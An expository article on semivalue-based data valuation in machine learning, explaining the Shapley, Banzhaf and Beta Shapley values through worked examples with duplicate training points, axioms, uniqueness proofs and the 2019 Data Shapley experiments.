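# Semivalues for Crediting Training Data: Shapley, Banzhaf and Beta Shapley

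## Training data as players in a cooperative game

Data valuation in machine learning tries to measure how much each training example contributes to a model. One family of methods, semivalues, comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how to divide the gains. A semivalue credits each player with a weighted average of what the player adds to groups of other players. The best known is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The Banzhaf value came out of the study of voting power in the 1960s, and Beta Shapley is a more recent set of semivalues designed for machine learning. They differ only in how much weight they give to groups of each size. Since 2019, researchers have applied semivalues to training data by treating the examples as the players and the trained model's performance as what they jointly produce.

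### From a dataset to a game

A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players, N, and a function that assigns a number to every subset of N. Game theorists call each subset a coalition and its number the coalition's worth. The players don't have to make moves, bargain or want anything. For example, three musicians who can perform alone, in pairs or as a trio form a cooperative game if the takings for every possible line-up are known.

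A training set becomes a cooperative game once one fixes a learning algorithm and a way to score models, as *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) does. The utility U(S) of a subset S is the score, on held-out examples, of a model trained only on S. For classifiers the score is usually accuracy, and *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) writes the utility as U(S) = acc(A(S)), where A is the learning algorithm. The game consists of the utilities of all subsets. Twenty examples already have more than a million subsets, so nobody computes every utility for a dataset of realistic size, but the game is still defined.

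Ghorbani and Zou allow a player to be a single example or any other source of data. In one of their experiments, on predicting cancer diagnoses, the players were 22 British health centres, each supplying many patients' records. The algorithm and the score are fixed parts of the game, so a record's value can change if either one changes. A patient's record may matter a great deal to a model that predicts whether someone will develop heart disease and very little to one that predicts the age at which the disease begins. It may also matter more to a logistic regression than to a neural network trained for the same purpose.

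The basic unit of credit is the marginal contribution, U(S with i) minus U(S), which is the change in utility when point i joins a subset S that lacks it. When people divide a profit, we usually expect this number to be zero or more. With training data it can be negative, as Liu (2020) points out in *Absolute Shapley Value*, because another example can make a model less accurate, most obviously when the example is mislabeled. The usual practice is to keep the minus sign, so harmful points get low or negative scores. Liu proposed taking the absolute value instead, because a large effect in either direction marks an influential point. This is a sensible measure of influence, but it discards the difference between helpful and damaging examples, which most users of data values want to know.

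### The utility of the empty set

Each point can join the empty set, so the game needs a value for U of that set. Game theory textbooks set it to zero, since a group with no members produces nothing. For a model trained on no data, the choice is less clear. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) uses the performance of the best constant predictor, a model that gives the same answer for every input. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case by a vote among the most similar training examples, *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) uses zero with one scoring rule. With another, it uses 1 divided by the number of possible labels, the success rate of a random guess.

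Suppose a constant predictor gets 50% of test cases right and a model trained on point a alone gets 80%. If the empty set scores zero, a's first-arrival contribution is 80 points of accuracy, 50 of which were available without any data. If the empty set scores 50, a's first-arrival contribution is 30. Changing the empty set's score shifts every point's first-arrival contribution by the same amount and leaves its other contributions unchanged, so it cannot change the order in which a given semivalue ranks the points. It can change the size of a payment, though, or turn a slightly negative score into a positive one, which matters to anyone who deletes all the points with negative values.

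The cleanest solution is to subtract the constant predictor's score from the utility of every subset. The empty set then has utility zero, as is conventional in game theory, and marginal contributions do not change because the subtracted score cancels out.

### Three points, two of them copies

In a small example game, the players are three training points. Points a and b are exact copies of each other, and c is different. The table gives the utility of each subset in percentage points of accuracy above a constant predictor.

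| Subset | Utility |
|---|---|
| no data | 0 |
| a | 30 |
| b | 30 |
| c | 15 |
| a and b | 30 |
| a and c | 40 |
| b and c | 40 |
| a, b and c | 40 |

One copy alone gives an accuracy of 30, and adding the second copy doesn't change it. Point c is worth only 15 alone, but it raises accuracy from 30 to 40 when added to either or both copies, because it carries some information that they lack. It adds 10 instead of 15 in those cases because its information partly overlaps with theirs.

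The oldest and simplest way to value the points is leave-one-out. It compares the full training set with the set that remains after the removal of one point, U(N) minus U(N without i). Statisticians have long used deletion of this sort to find influential observations in a regression, and Kwon and Zou show that Cook's distance, a standard diagnostic for the purpose, is built from the same full-set comparison. In the example the sums are short:

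- Without a, the set {b, c} still scores 40, so a gets 40 − 40 = 0.
- Without b, the set {a, c} scores 40, so b also gets 0.
- Without c, the set {a, b} scores 30, so c gets 40 − 30 = 10.

These leave-one-out scores are correct for deleting a single point, since removing either a or b alone loses nothing. But they are misleading as shares of credit. They rank c as the most valuable point and the copies as worthless, yet removing both copies drops the model from 40 to 15. Neither copy's score reflects this 25-point loss, because each copy makes up for the absence of the other. Someone with room for only one point who trusted the ranking would keep c and get 15, when either copy would have given 30. The scores must also be recomputed after every deletion, since removing a raises b's score from 0 to 25.

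Copies are common in practice, since web pages, photographs and patient records are often duplicated, and the failure also occurs with ordinary models. Liu notes that in a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a few critical examples, an exact copy reduces a point's leave-one-out value to zero however important the point is. Zhang and colleagues drew a small two-dimensional dataset, valued its points with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and then added a copy of every point. Only three training points had non-zero leave-one-out values before the copying and none did afterwards, while most of the non-zero Shapley and Banzhaf values stayed non-zero.

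Near-copies have the same effect. In a toy dataset made of clusters, *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) reports a non-zero leave-one-out value only for the one point with no neighbour in its cluster. Bai and Zhi (2026) generalize this result in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* Their model divides the data into groups of interchangeable points, any one of which teaches the learner everything its group can. If every group has at least two members, every point has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero, however valuable the data are as a whole. Real examples are never perfectly interchangeable, so actual scores will be small rather than zero, but small scores are hard to distinguish from training noise.

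Leave-one-out scores can vanish because the training data are redundant or because the training set is large. *Scalability vs. Utility* (Jia, Wu et al., 2019) computes exact leave-one-out scores for a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose performance is measured by the share of the K nearest training points that have the correct label. When one of those K points is removed, the next nearest replaces it, so the performance changes only if exactly one of the two has the correct label. Removing any other point changes nothing. With K = 5 and 1,000 training points, at least 995 points get a value of zero for any one test case, whether or not they are mislabelled.

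The same paper considers learning algorithms that add noise to limit how much any single example can affect the model. It derives upper bounds on the leave-one-out and Shapley values for these algorithms. The bound for leave-one-out shrinks faster as the dataset grows than the bound for the Shapley value, which also counts contributions to small subsets. This suggests that leave-one-out is less able to separate good points from bad, but it doesn't prove it, because the actual values could be below the bounds.

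Interactions between points can also make leave-one-out assign too much credit. Suppose two points don't improve accuracy separately but raise it by 10 together. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so each scores 10, and the scores add up to twice the gain.

### Contributions at every size

Leave-one-out measures only what point i adds when all the other points are already present. The size-averaged contribution D_s(i) extends this to smaller subsets. For each size s from 0 to n − 1, it is the average of what i adds to each subset of s points that lacks i. In the example, s can be 0, 1 or 2.

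Point a adds 30 to the empty set. Among subsets of size one, it adds 30 − 30 = 0 to {b} and 40 − 15 = 25 to {c}, for an average of 12.5. It adds nothing to {b, c}, the only subset of size two without a. Point b has the same figures because it is a copy of a. Point c adds 15 to the empty set. It adds 10 to {a} and 10 to {b}, so its average at size one is 10, and it adds 10 to {a, b}.

| Size of the subset joined | 0 | 1 | 2 |
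|---|---|---|---|
| Point a (and b) | 30 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Point c | 15 | 10 | 10 |

The last column is leave-one-out, which misses how useful a copy is to a small training set. The other two columns show this usefulness and how it falls as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to already contain the other copy. Point c's usefulness falls much less.

A semivalue takes a weighted average of each row, giving each size s a weight q_s. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Point a therefore receives 30q_0 + 12.5q_1, and point c receives 15q_0 + 10q_1 + 10q_2, so a ranks above c whenever 15q_0 + 2.5q_1 is greater than 10q_2. Which point is more valuable depends on the choice of weights. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest size and ranks c above a. The Shapley value weights every size equally, the Banzhaf value concentrates on the middle sizes when there are many points,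 and Beta Shapley has two adjustable parameters that shift the weights towards small or large subsets.

### Why researchers turned to economics

In 2019, two groups working in parallel began treating training data as players in a cooperative game. One was Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou at Stanford, and the other, led by Ruoxi Jia and David Dao, published *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019). *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), a fairly critical study, credits both groups as the pioneers.

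Before either group's work, others had used the Shapley value to price private information and to measure the importance of features, the input variables of a model, according to *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020). Jia and colleagues add that earlier work on the value of personal data had kept to stylised examples, where utility was simple enough for the answer to be a formula. The new element was to use the measured performance of a trained model as the utility.

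Jia and colleagues had a partly practical motive. They were building a data market with a large American hospital, in which patients would submit parts of their medical records and analysts would pay to train models on them, and they needed a way to split each payment among the patients. *What is my data worth?* (Jia, 2020) lists the main existing methods for pricing data: charging by the query, fitting a price to attributes such as the age of the data, and holding auctions. None of these methods considered how much a given record helped with the buyer's task.

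Cooperative game theory offered a way to do that, because valuing data has the same structure as dividing joint profits, a problem economists had studied for decades. If a model earns a profit, valuing its data means dividing that profit among the data's sources. Leave-one-out fails because a point's worth depends on which other points are present, as the copies show, and a cooperative game accounts for this by recording the worth of every combination. Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021), an article based on an interview with Zou, traces the idea to a question Shapley took up in 1951, how a team should split a bonus fairly among its members. Shapley stated a few conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Researchers who had been choosing scores by habit could now debate which conditions a score should meet.

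Both groups had uses in mind other than payment, the first of which was finding bad labels. Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabelled 600 of 3,000 training messages for a spam filter and 100 of 1,000 training pictures for each of two image classifiers, one for flowers and one for clothing. They then inspected the points in order of value, starting with the lowest. For all three models, ranking by Shapley value exposed the wrong labels with the fewest inspections. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the flower classifier, a logistic regression, but for the other two it did about as well as checking at random.

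Data values can also guide which data to add or remove. A model trained on the values of 1,000 patients in UK Biobank, a large British medical database, predicted how valuable a new patient's record would be and was used to rank 2,000 candidates. Adding patients in that order improved the prediction of breast and skin cancer more than adding them at random or by leave-one-out. In another experiment, 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from an image search were scored by how much they helped on expert-labelled medical photographs. Deleting the pictures with negative values and giving more weight to the best of the rest raised accuracy across seven kinds of lesion from 29.6% to 37.8%.

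The language of fair shares most strongly suggests paying contributors, a use on which the founders differed in emphasis. Jia and colleagues present the Shapley value as a way to distribute revenue to the people who supplied the data. Ghorbani and Zou open with the same question, but they write that they do not propose to pay people exactly according to their value, because the calculation leaves out privacy and personal attachment to data. Zou later told Stanford HAI that the value is not an intrinsic property of a piece of data, since blood sugar readings may be worth more than blood pressure readings for predicting diabetes and less for predicting heart disease.

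## The Shapley value and its axioms

Game theory assumed that players can put a value on any prospect they face, including the prospect of playing a game. But before Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, nobody had a general way to value games in which players gain by cooperating. Shapley proposed three axioms and showed that only one rule satisfies them. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". How the coalition is drawn determines how much weight each coalition size gets.

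### Averaging over joining orders

Suppose the training points join the dataset one at a time in random order, and each receives the change in utility it causes on arrival. A point's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders. There are n! orders of n points, so the example with two copies, a and b, and a different point, c, has six.

| Joining order | a receives | b receives | c receives | Total |
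|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| a, c, b | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| c, a, b | 25 | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Average | 14.17 | 14.17 | 11.67 | 40 |

Point a receives 30 when it comes first, 25 when it comes after c but before b, and nothing when it comes after b. Averaged over the orderings, the copies a and b each score higher than c, whereas leave-one-out gave c a score of 10 and the copies zero.

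The Shapley value is also the plain average of the size-averaged contributions:

value of i = [D_0(i) + D_1(i) + … + D_(n−1)(i)] / n

In a random order, point i is equally likely to arrive in any of the n positions. If s points precede it, they are equally likely to be any s of the others, so i's average credit in that position is D_s(i). The Shapley value therefore gives every size s the same weight, q_s = 1/n. It is (30 + 12.5 + 0)/3 = 14.17 for point a and (15 + 10 + 10)/3 = 11.67 for point c, as before.

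The Shapley value weights each subset size equally, so individual subsets get very unequal weights. With 21 training points, a given point can join one subset of size zero and 184,756 subsets of size ten. The empty set gets a weight of 1/21, while the 184,756 subsets of size ten share a weight of 1/21.

### The four axioms

Textbooks now usually state four axioms, because Shapley folded two of them into one. They assume that the empty set has utility zero.

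- Linearity: if a utility function is the sum of two others, each point's value is the sum of its values under those two, and multiplying the utility by a constant multiplies every value by the same constant.
- Symmetry: two points that add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them have the same value.
- Dummy: a point that adds its stand-alone utility to every subset has exactly that utility as its value. In particular, a point that never changes anything has value zero.
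- Efficiency: the values of all points add up to U(N), the utility of the full set.

The average over joining orders satisfies all four axioms. Marginal contributions add when utilities add, which gives linearity. Swapping two equivalent points in every order exchanges their marginal contributions, so their averages are equal. A dummy's marginal contribution is the same in every order, so its average is that same amount. In each order the utility starts at zero and ends at U(N), so the marginal contributions sum to U(N), as the last column of the table shows, and so do their averages.

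Leave-one-out also satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but it fails efficiency, since its scores in the example sum to 10 instead of 40. Ghorbani and Zou list three conditions for equitable valuation: zero value for a point that never changes anything, symmetry, and linearity. They state that any rule meeting all three must be the Shapley formula up to a constant factor, and that leave-one-out doesn't meet them. Both statements are wrong as written, because the list omits efficiency. Jia and colleagues include it under the name group rationality, arguing that a rational group would expect to distribute everything it earns.

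One could try to repair leave-one-out by scaling its scores to add up to the right total. In the example this means multiplying by four, which gives c all 40 points and the copies nothing. Jia and colleagues prove that this rescaling also breaks linearity. Each utility function needs its own multiplier, so the rescaled scores for two tasks generally don't add up to the rescaled scores for the tasks combined.

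### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The uniqueness proof breaks a game into very simple games in which the axioms leave no choice, and then adds the results.

The simple games are unanimity games. Pick a group of points R. Every subset that includes all of R has utility 1, and every other subset has utility 0. Any game is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by a number that economists call the Harsanyi dividend of its group. The dividend of a subset is the part of its utility that its smaller subsets don't already account for, so one can work the dividends out from the smallest subsets upwards. In the example:

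- The single points a, b and c have dividends equal to their own utilities, 30, 30 and 15.
- The pair {a, b} has utility 30, and its members' dividends sum to 60, so the pair's dividend is −30. The second copy repeats everything in the first.
- The pairs {a, c} and {b, c} each have utility 40 against 45 for their members, so each has a dividend of −5.
- The dividends found so far sum to 35, and the full set has utility 40, so its dividend is 5. The overlap between c and the copies is the same in both pairs, and this last term restores what the pairs subtract twice.

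The utility of any subset is the sum of the dividends of all subsets it contains, including itself. Each subset's dividend is therefore its utility minus the dividends of the smaller subsets within it, so the game can be decomposed into dividends in only one way.

In a single unanimity game on R, multiplied by its dividend d, points outside R never add anything, so by the dummy axiom they get zero. Points inside R are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same amount. By efficiency these amounts sum to d, so each member of R gets d divided by the size of R. By linearity, a point's value in the whole game is the sum of its shares from all the scaled unanimity games.

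| Subset | Dividend | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30 | 30 | | |
| b | 30 | | 30 | |
| c | 15 | | | 15 |
| a and b | −30 | −15 | −15 | |
| a and c | −5 | −2.5 | | −2.5 |
| b and c | −5 | | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| a, b and c | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Total | 40 | 14.17 | 14.17 | 11.67 |

Any rule that satisfies the axioms must produce these numbers. The average over joining orders satisfies the axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

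Dividends also make the flaw in leave-one-out easier to see. In a unanimity game on R, removing any one member of R reduces the utility to zero, so leave-one-out gives every member the full dividend, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally among them. Leave-one-out therefore gives point a a value of 30 − 30 − 5 + 5 = 0. Both copies receive the full −30 for duplication, although only one of them is redundant.

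Dubey (2024), in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, reaches the same rule without mentioning coalitions. Dubey describes a game as a list of facilities, each with a fixed cost that its users split equally. Every game can be described this way, and the split always gives the Shapley value. In the example, one can replace facilities with pieces of information and costs with accuracy. Information that only a and b contain is worth 25 points, information that only c contains is worth 10, and information common to all three is worth 5. A subset's score is the total worth of the pieces that at least one member contains. Each copy gets half of 25 plus a third of 5, which is 14.17, and c gets 10 plus a third of 5, which is 11.67.

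Dubey put the cost-sharing question to high school students, fashion designers, actors and politicians who knew no game theory, and all of them gave the equal split as the obvious answer. This is decent evidence that the rule matches common intuition about shared costs. The intuition is weaker when training points help each other. If two points are useless apart and worth 10 together, we have to describe them as sharing a piece worth −10, and it is hard to say what that piece would be.

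The Shapley value also follows uniquely from different or weaker axioms. Linearity looks more like a bookkeeping rule than a principle of fairness, and *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces both it and the dummy axiom with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's value must be at least as large too. Together with symmetry and efficiency, it again leaves only the Shapley value. For data, strong monotonicity means that if a new learning algorithm increases a record's marginal contribution to every subset, the record's credit can't fall.

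The proof above also applies the axioms to unanimity games, which no real learning algorithm would produce. A sceptic could therefore accept the axioms for actual models but doubt them for these games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms need to hold only for the game in question, its subgames, and the sums and differences of these. A subgame is the same training problem with only some of the points available. Each unanimity game in the proof, multiplied by its dividend, is such a combination.

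### What the axioms mean for training data

Linearity is the most useful axiom in practice. Ghorbani and Zou note that a model's performance is normally a sum over test examples, so a training point has a value for each test example, and its overall value is the sum of those values. If the test set contains 1,000 patients, one can see which patients a training record helps and which it harms. One can also recompute the overall values for a different mix of patients without training more models. Jia and colleagues add that when several buyers use the same data for different purposes, each can calculate its own shares separately. The decomposition doesn't work for some common scores that aren't sums over test examples, such as the F1 score, a ratio that combines missed cases with false alarms.

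Adding up values across test examples also discards information. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that two training points can have the same total even though they help with different classes of test examples. The totals alone don't show that the two points complement each other.

Symmetry means that credit depends only on what a point does to the utility, not on its label or position. This suits a dataset with no natural order, but is more doubtful when some points derive from others. If b is a copy of a, then b could not have arrived before a. Only three of the six joining orders put a before b, and averaging over those gives 28.33 to a, nothing to b, and 11.67 to c. The total is still 40 and c's share hasn't changed, but a now gets all the credit that it had split with b. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) also gives up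 symmetry, with an asymmetric version of Data Shapley that accounts for the structure of the data.

The dummy axiom protects contributors from dilution. If someone adds a thousand blank records that the learning algorithm ignores, each blank gets zero and everyone else's value stays the same. The axiom rarely applies to real examples, though. Even a picture that makes no difference to a large training set usually makes some difference to a very small one, so it isn't a dummy. Copies aren't dummies either, since each is worth 30 when it arrives first.

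Efficiency is the hardest of the four axioms to justify for data, because it assumes there is a total worth dividing. Shapley assumed transferable utility, meaning that players can transfer their gains to one another like money. Accuracy can't be transferred this way, so a share such as 14.17 of the 40 points of accuracy becomes a payment only once someone decides how much money the accuracy is worth.

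That decision can change who gets the most. Suppose a buyer pays $600 for the model in the example. Splitting the money in proportion to the accuracy shares gives $212.50 to each copy and $175 to c. If the buyer instead pays $600 only for a model that reaches the full 40 points, there is revenue only when the training set contains c and at least one copy. Point c completes such a set in four of the six joining orders and each copy does so in one, so the Shapley value of the revenue gives $400 to c and $100 to each copy. When the aim is to divide revenue, it makes more sense to use revenue as the utility function from the start.

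Efficiency also fixes the average value at U(N)/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows. Jia and colleagues call a learning algorithm stable if removing one of s training points changes the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) by at most C/s, for some constant C. They prove that the Shapley values of any two points then differ by at most 2C(1 + ln(n−1))/(n−1), and suggest dividing the total equally for such algorithms. With 1,001 points, the bound is about 0.016C, while the average value is about a thousandth of the total. The differences become small in absolute terms, but the bound still allows one contributor to be paid several times as much as another.

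Some uses of data values do not involve dividing a total among the training examples. A researcher looking for mislabeled examples, for instance, needs only a ranking, and Tian and colleagues note that the efficiency axiom, which fixes the sum of the values, can then be less important. Dropping this axiom gives the wider family of semivalues.

Under the axioms, a record's value depends only on the utilities of the coalitions, not on how the record was obtained. A scan that took a hospital a year to obtain and a picture from an image search get the same credit if they have the same effect on every subset. Dubey points out that dependence on utilities alone was itself an axiom in Shapley's 1951 working paper, which later authors forgot. A point's value also depends on the particular dataset that contains it. To reduce this dependence, *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* defines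 a point's value as its expected Data Shapley value over random datasets of a fixed size that contain it.

### The experiments of 2019

Besides searching for wrong labels, Ghorbani and Zou tested whether removing high-value points harms a model more than removing others. They used the UK Biobank training sets for breast and skin cancer, each with 500 people who later received the diagnosis and 500 who didn't, and 285 features per person. A logistic regression trained on all the records was right 68.7% of the time for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer; guessing would give 50%. They computed the values on one set of test patients and measured the results on another, so the ranking couldn't look good just by fitting its own test set.

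Removing the most valuable patients first made the predictions worse. Removing the least valuable first made them better, which means that some records were harming the predictions. Ranking by Shapley value worked better than ranking by leave-one-out on these data and on 40 artificial datasets with 50 features each, half with a linear relationship between features and labels and half with a cubic one. For training sets of both 100 and 1,000 points, the points with the highest Shapley values mattered more to the model's accuracy than those that leave-one-out ranked highest.

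Both founding papers found that values fall when data get worse. Ghorbani and Zou added random noise to 100 of 1,000 pictures of dogs and fish, and did this ten times at each noise level. The average value of the noisy pictures, compared with the clean ones, fell as the noise increased. Jia and colleagues added noise to half of a set of handwritten digits and saw the same decline. They were interested in privacy, because people can protect their data by adding noise, and the result suggests that doing so would reduce their payment.

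Jia and colleagues also studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Training on them can make a model harder to fool. As the share of adversarial examples in the test set rose, the adversarial training examples gained value and the ordinary ones lost it. Adversarial training examples were worth more when the same attack method had produced the test examples. The experiment directly shows that the choice of test set largely determines which data are valuable. It did not include a comparison with leave-one-out.

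Ghorbani and Zou made practical use of this dependence. They trained a gender-recognition model on face photographs, of which only 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people, and valued each photograph by how much it helped on a balanced test collection. Deleting and reweighting photographs, as they had done with the skin pictures, raised accuracy on the balanced collection from 84.1% to 91.5%. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth showed women. In a similar test, a model that assigned disease codes to a university hospital's veterinary notes improved from 87.5% to 90.1% on notes from a private practice. Both gains are relative to the unadjusted model, so it's unclear how much a simpler correction, such as giving more weight to photographs of women, would have achieved.

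The values of the 22 British health centres depended heavily on the type of model. Over ten cancers, the rank correlation between the centres' values under a logistic regression and under a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) ranged from 0.18 to 0.80, with an average of about 0.5. Between a logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier, the average was 0.32, and for one cancer the correlation was negative. This should worry anyone who wants to pay people by these values, because a centre could rank high or low depending on a choice of model that it has no say in.

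Ghorbani and Zou also divided 60,000 hospital records into 146 groups by age, race and gender, and valued each group by how useful it was for predicting which patients would return to hospital. Older patients and women tended to have higher values, and racial minorities lower ones. These values reasonably describe what helped that model, which was right only 58.4% of the time, but it would be hard to defend paying people according to them.

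A negative value can also be informative. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's records had a clearly negative value. Ghorbani and Zou found that age, the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham. They suggest this as a possible explanation, and with 22 centres and several diseases, some odd results are likely to occur by chance.

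The best support for Data Shapley in these papers comes from experiments in which the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the data. Mislabeled examples and noisy images are worse than clean data in almost any subset, so a method that evaluates many subsets is likely to find them. Results for choosing among ordinary data have been less consistent. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* reports that some later studies found the highest-valued points made much better training sets than random points, while others found no advantage.

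None of the 2019 experiments tests efficiency. Ranking points, deleting those below zero, and weighting the rest in proportion to their values would all give the same result if every value were ten times larger. The comparisons with leave-one-out are evidence for considering subsets of many sizes, but they don't show whether every size should count equally.

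## Semivalues: the rules that remain without efficiency

Efficiency is a natural requirement when there is something to divide. In the 1970s some game theorists asked instead how good it is to hold a particular position in a game. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, worked out every rule that remains when efficiency is dropped as an axiom. They wanted to describe each player's prospects, which don't have to add up to a fixed total. For example, two candidates for the same job can each reasonably put their chances at 60% if they have different information. Weber drew the same distinction in *Probabilistic values for games* (2009, first printed in 1988) between shares of a common pot, which should add up to the pot, and players' own assessments of their positions, which need not.

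### The axioms

Dubey and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of players, of whom only a finite number matter in any one game. For data, this means one rule must work for datasets of every size. They require the rule to satisfy four axioms.

- Linearity: values add up and scale with the utility, as they do for the Shapley value.
- Symmetry: relabelling the points relabels their values and changes nothing else.
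- Monotonicity: if adding points never lowers the utility of any subset, no point has a negative value.
- Projection: if every point adds a fixed amount whatever subset it joins, that amount is its value.

A rule that meets all four axioms is a semivalue. Projection is a weak form of the dummy axiom, since it applies only when every point in the game is a dummy. Shapley didn't need monotonicity as an axiom, because the average over joining orders is already monotone. Without efficiency, monotonicity has to be an axiom, or a rule could penalise points for being helpful.

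### One weight for each subset size

For a dataset of fixed size n, the semivalues are exactly the weighted averages of the size-averaged contributions:

value of i = q_0 D_0(i) + q_1 D_1(i) + … + q_(n−1) D_(n−1)(i)

The weights can be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and different weights give different semivalues.

The proof uses the unanimity games again, in which a subset has utility 1 if it contains every member of some group R and 0 otherwise. Points outside R never change the utility in such a game. The axioms force their value to be zero, though the 1979 paper assumes this without proof. Suppose point i never changes the utility in a game where adding data never lowers it. By monotonicity, i's value is at least zero. Now subtract this game from an additive game in which i is worth nothing and every other point is worth some large amount. If that amount is large enough, adding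 data never lowers the utility in the new game either, so i's value there is also at least zero. By projection, i's value in the additive game is zero, so by linearity its value in the new game is minus its value in the original. Since both values are at least zero, both must be zero.

The members of R are interchangeable, so they all receive the same amount, which by symmetry depends only on the size of R. Every game is a sum of scaled unanimity games, so n numbers, one for each possible size of R, describe a semivalue completely. There are also n elementary rules, each of which credits a point with D_s(i) for a single size s, and none of them is a combination of the others. Since n independent rules can be combined to match any n numbers, every semivalue is a weighted sum of the elementary rules.

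Threshold games then show that the weights can't be negative. In a threshold game, a subset has utility 1 if it contains more than k points and 0 otherwise. A point changes the utility only when it joins exactly k others, so every point's value is q_k. Adding a point never lowers the utility, so monotonicity requires q_k to be at least zero. Finally, the weights must sum to 1, because in a game where only point i counts and always adds 1, i's value is the sum of the weights, and projection sets that value to 1.

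The threshold game also shows why the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. The full set has utility 1 and each of the n points receives q_k, so the values total n × q_k. For this total to be 1 at every threshold, every weight must be 1/n. The totals for other semivalues can be far from 1. With 1,001 points and a model that works only when it has more than 500 of them, the Banzhaf values total about 25. The leave-one-out values total zero, because the model still works after any one point is removed from the full set. If the model needs all 1,001 points, the leave-one-out values total 1,001.

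Kwon and Zou also state that two semivalues are identical if their values have the same total in every game. Threshold games make this easy to see, because every weight can be worked out from their totals. Kwon and Zou suggest that someone who knows the right total can use it to choose the weights. But this requires the right total for every game, and the total for one dataset does little to narrow down the weights. In the example with two copies and a different point c, a rule with weight 6/13 on size zero and 7/13 on size two gives 13.85 to each copy and 12.31 to c. These values add up to 40, as the Shapley values do.

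Kwon and Zou's definition of a semivalue also differs slightly from the original because it leaves out monotonicity. It requires only linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, so their version of the theorem allows any real weights with the right sum. Wang and Jia restate it in the same form. Under that version, weights of −1, 1 and 1 would be allowed for three points. They would give each copy −30 + 12.5 + 0 = −17.5, although neither copy ever lowers the accuracy of any subset. The rules that these papers recommend all have non-negative weights, so the omission doesn't affect them, but it would matter to someone using a computer to search for the best weights. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) includes the sign condition in its definition.

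### Datasets that can grow

Nothing so far connects the weights for 1,000 points with the weights for 1,001. If we add a blank record to a dataset of 1,000 points and the learning algorithm ignores it, the game hasn't really changed, so a sensible rule should give the points the same values as before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, turn this into an axiom called consistency. Under this axiom, if a new player always adds the same amount, that player's value is that amount and everyone else's value stays the same.

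Consistency excludes many weightings that are acceptable for a single n. Suppose that in the three-point example all the weight is on size one, so a point always joins one of the other two. Then a is worth 12.5 and c is worth 10. Now add a blank record d and keep the weight on size one. Point a can join b, c or d, adding 0, 25 or 30 respectively, so its value rises to 18.33. Point c's value rises to 11.67, so adding a record that does nothing has changed both values.

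No other weighting of the four points would fix this. By symmetry, b, c or d could be the blank point, so a would have to join a group containing exactly one of b and c, exactly one of b and d, and exactly one of c and d. No such group exists. Kwon and Zou's experiments include a rule of this type, LOO-First, which credits each point with D_1(i) alone. It is a semivalue for any particular dataset, but it cannot be extended consistently to larger ones.

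Dubey and colleagues prove that the weightings that do extend are exactly those that come from a mixing measure, a probability distribution over numbers t between 0 and 1. The value of point i is the average amount that i adds to a random subset, formed by drawing t from the measure and including each other point independently with probability t. The weight q_s is the chance that this subset has s points, which is the average of C(n−1, s) t^s (1−t)^(n−1−s) over the measure, where C(n−1, s) is the number of subsets of size s among the other n−1 points. Each mixing measure gives a different semivalue.

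Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, describes the same process as a series of arrivals. The other players arrive at independent, uniformly random times between 0 and 1. Player i's arrival time is drawn from the mixing measure, and i joins whoever is already there. For the Shapley value, i's arrival time is also uniformly random. For the Banzhaf value, i always arrives at time 1/2, when each other player has arrived with probability 1/2.

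Dubey and colleagues prove the theorem in two ways. One proof follows what happens when a blank record joins. Let p_n(s) be the chance that i joins one particular subset of s points in a dataset of n. After the blank arrives, joining that subset can mean joining it with the blank or without it, so

p_n(s) = p_(n+1)(s) + p_(n+1)(s+1)

Let m_k be the chance that i joins after all k others in a dataset of k + 1 points. The equation gives every other weight by repeated subtraction. With three points, the chance that a joins b alone is m_1 − m_2, and the chance that a joins the empty set is 1 − 2m_1 + m_2. All these differences must be non-negative for every n. By a classical theorem about moments, any sequence that starts at 1 and has this property consists of the averages of 1, t, t² and so on under exactly one probability distribution on [0,1], which is the mixing measure.

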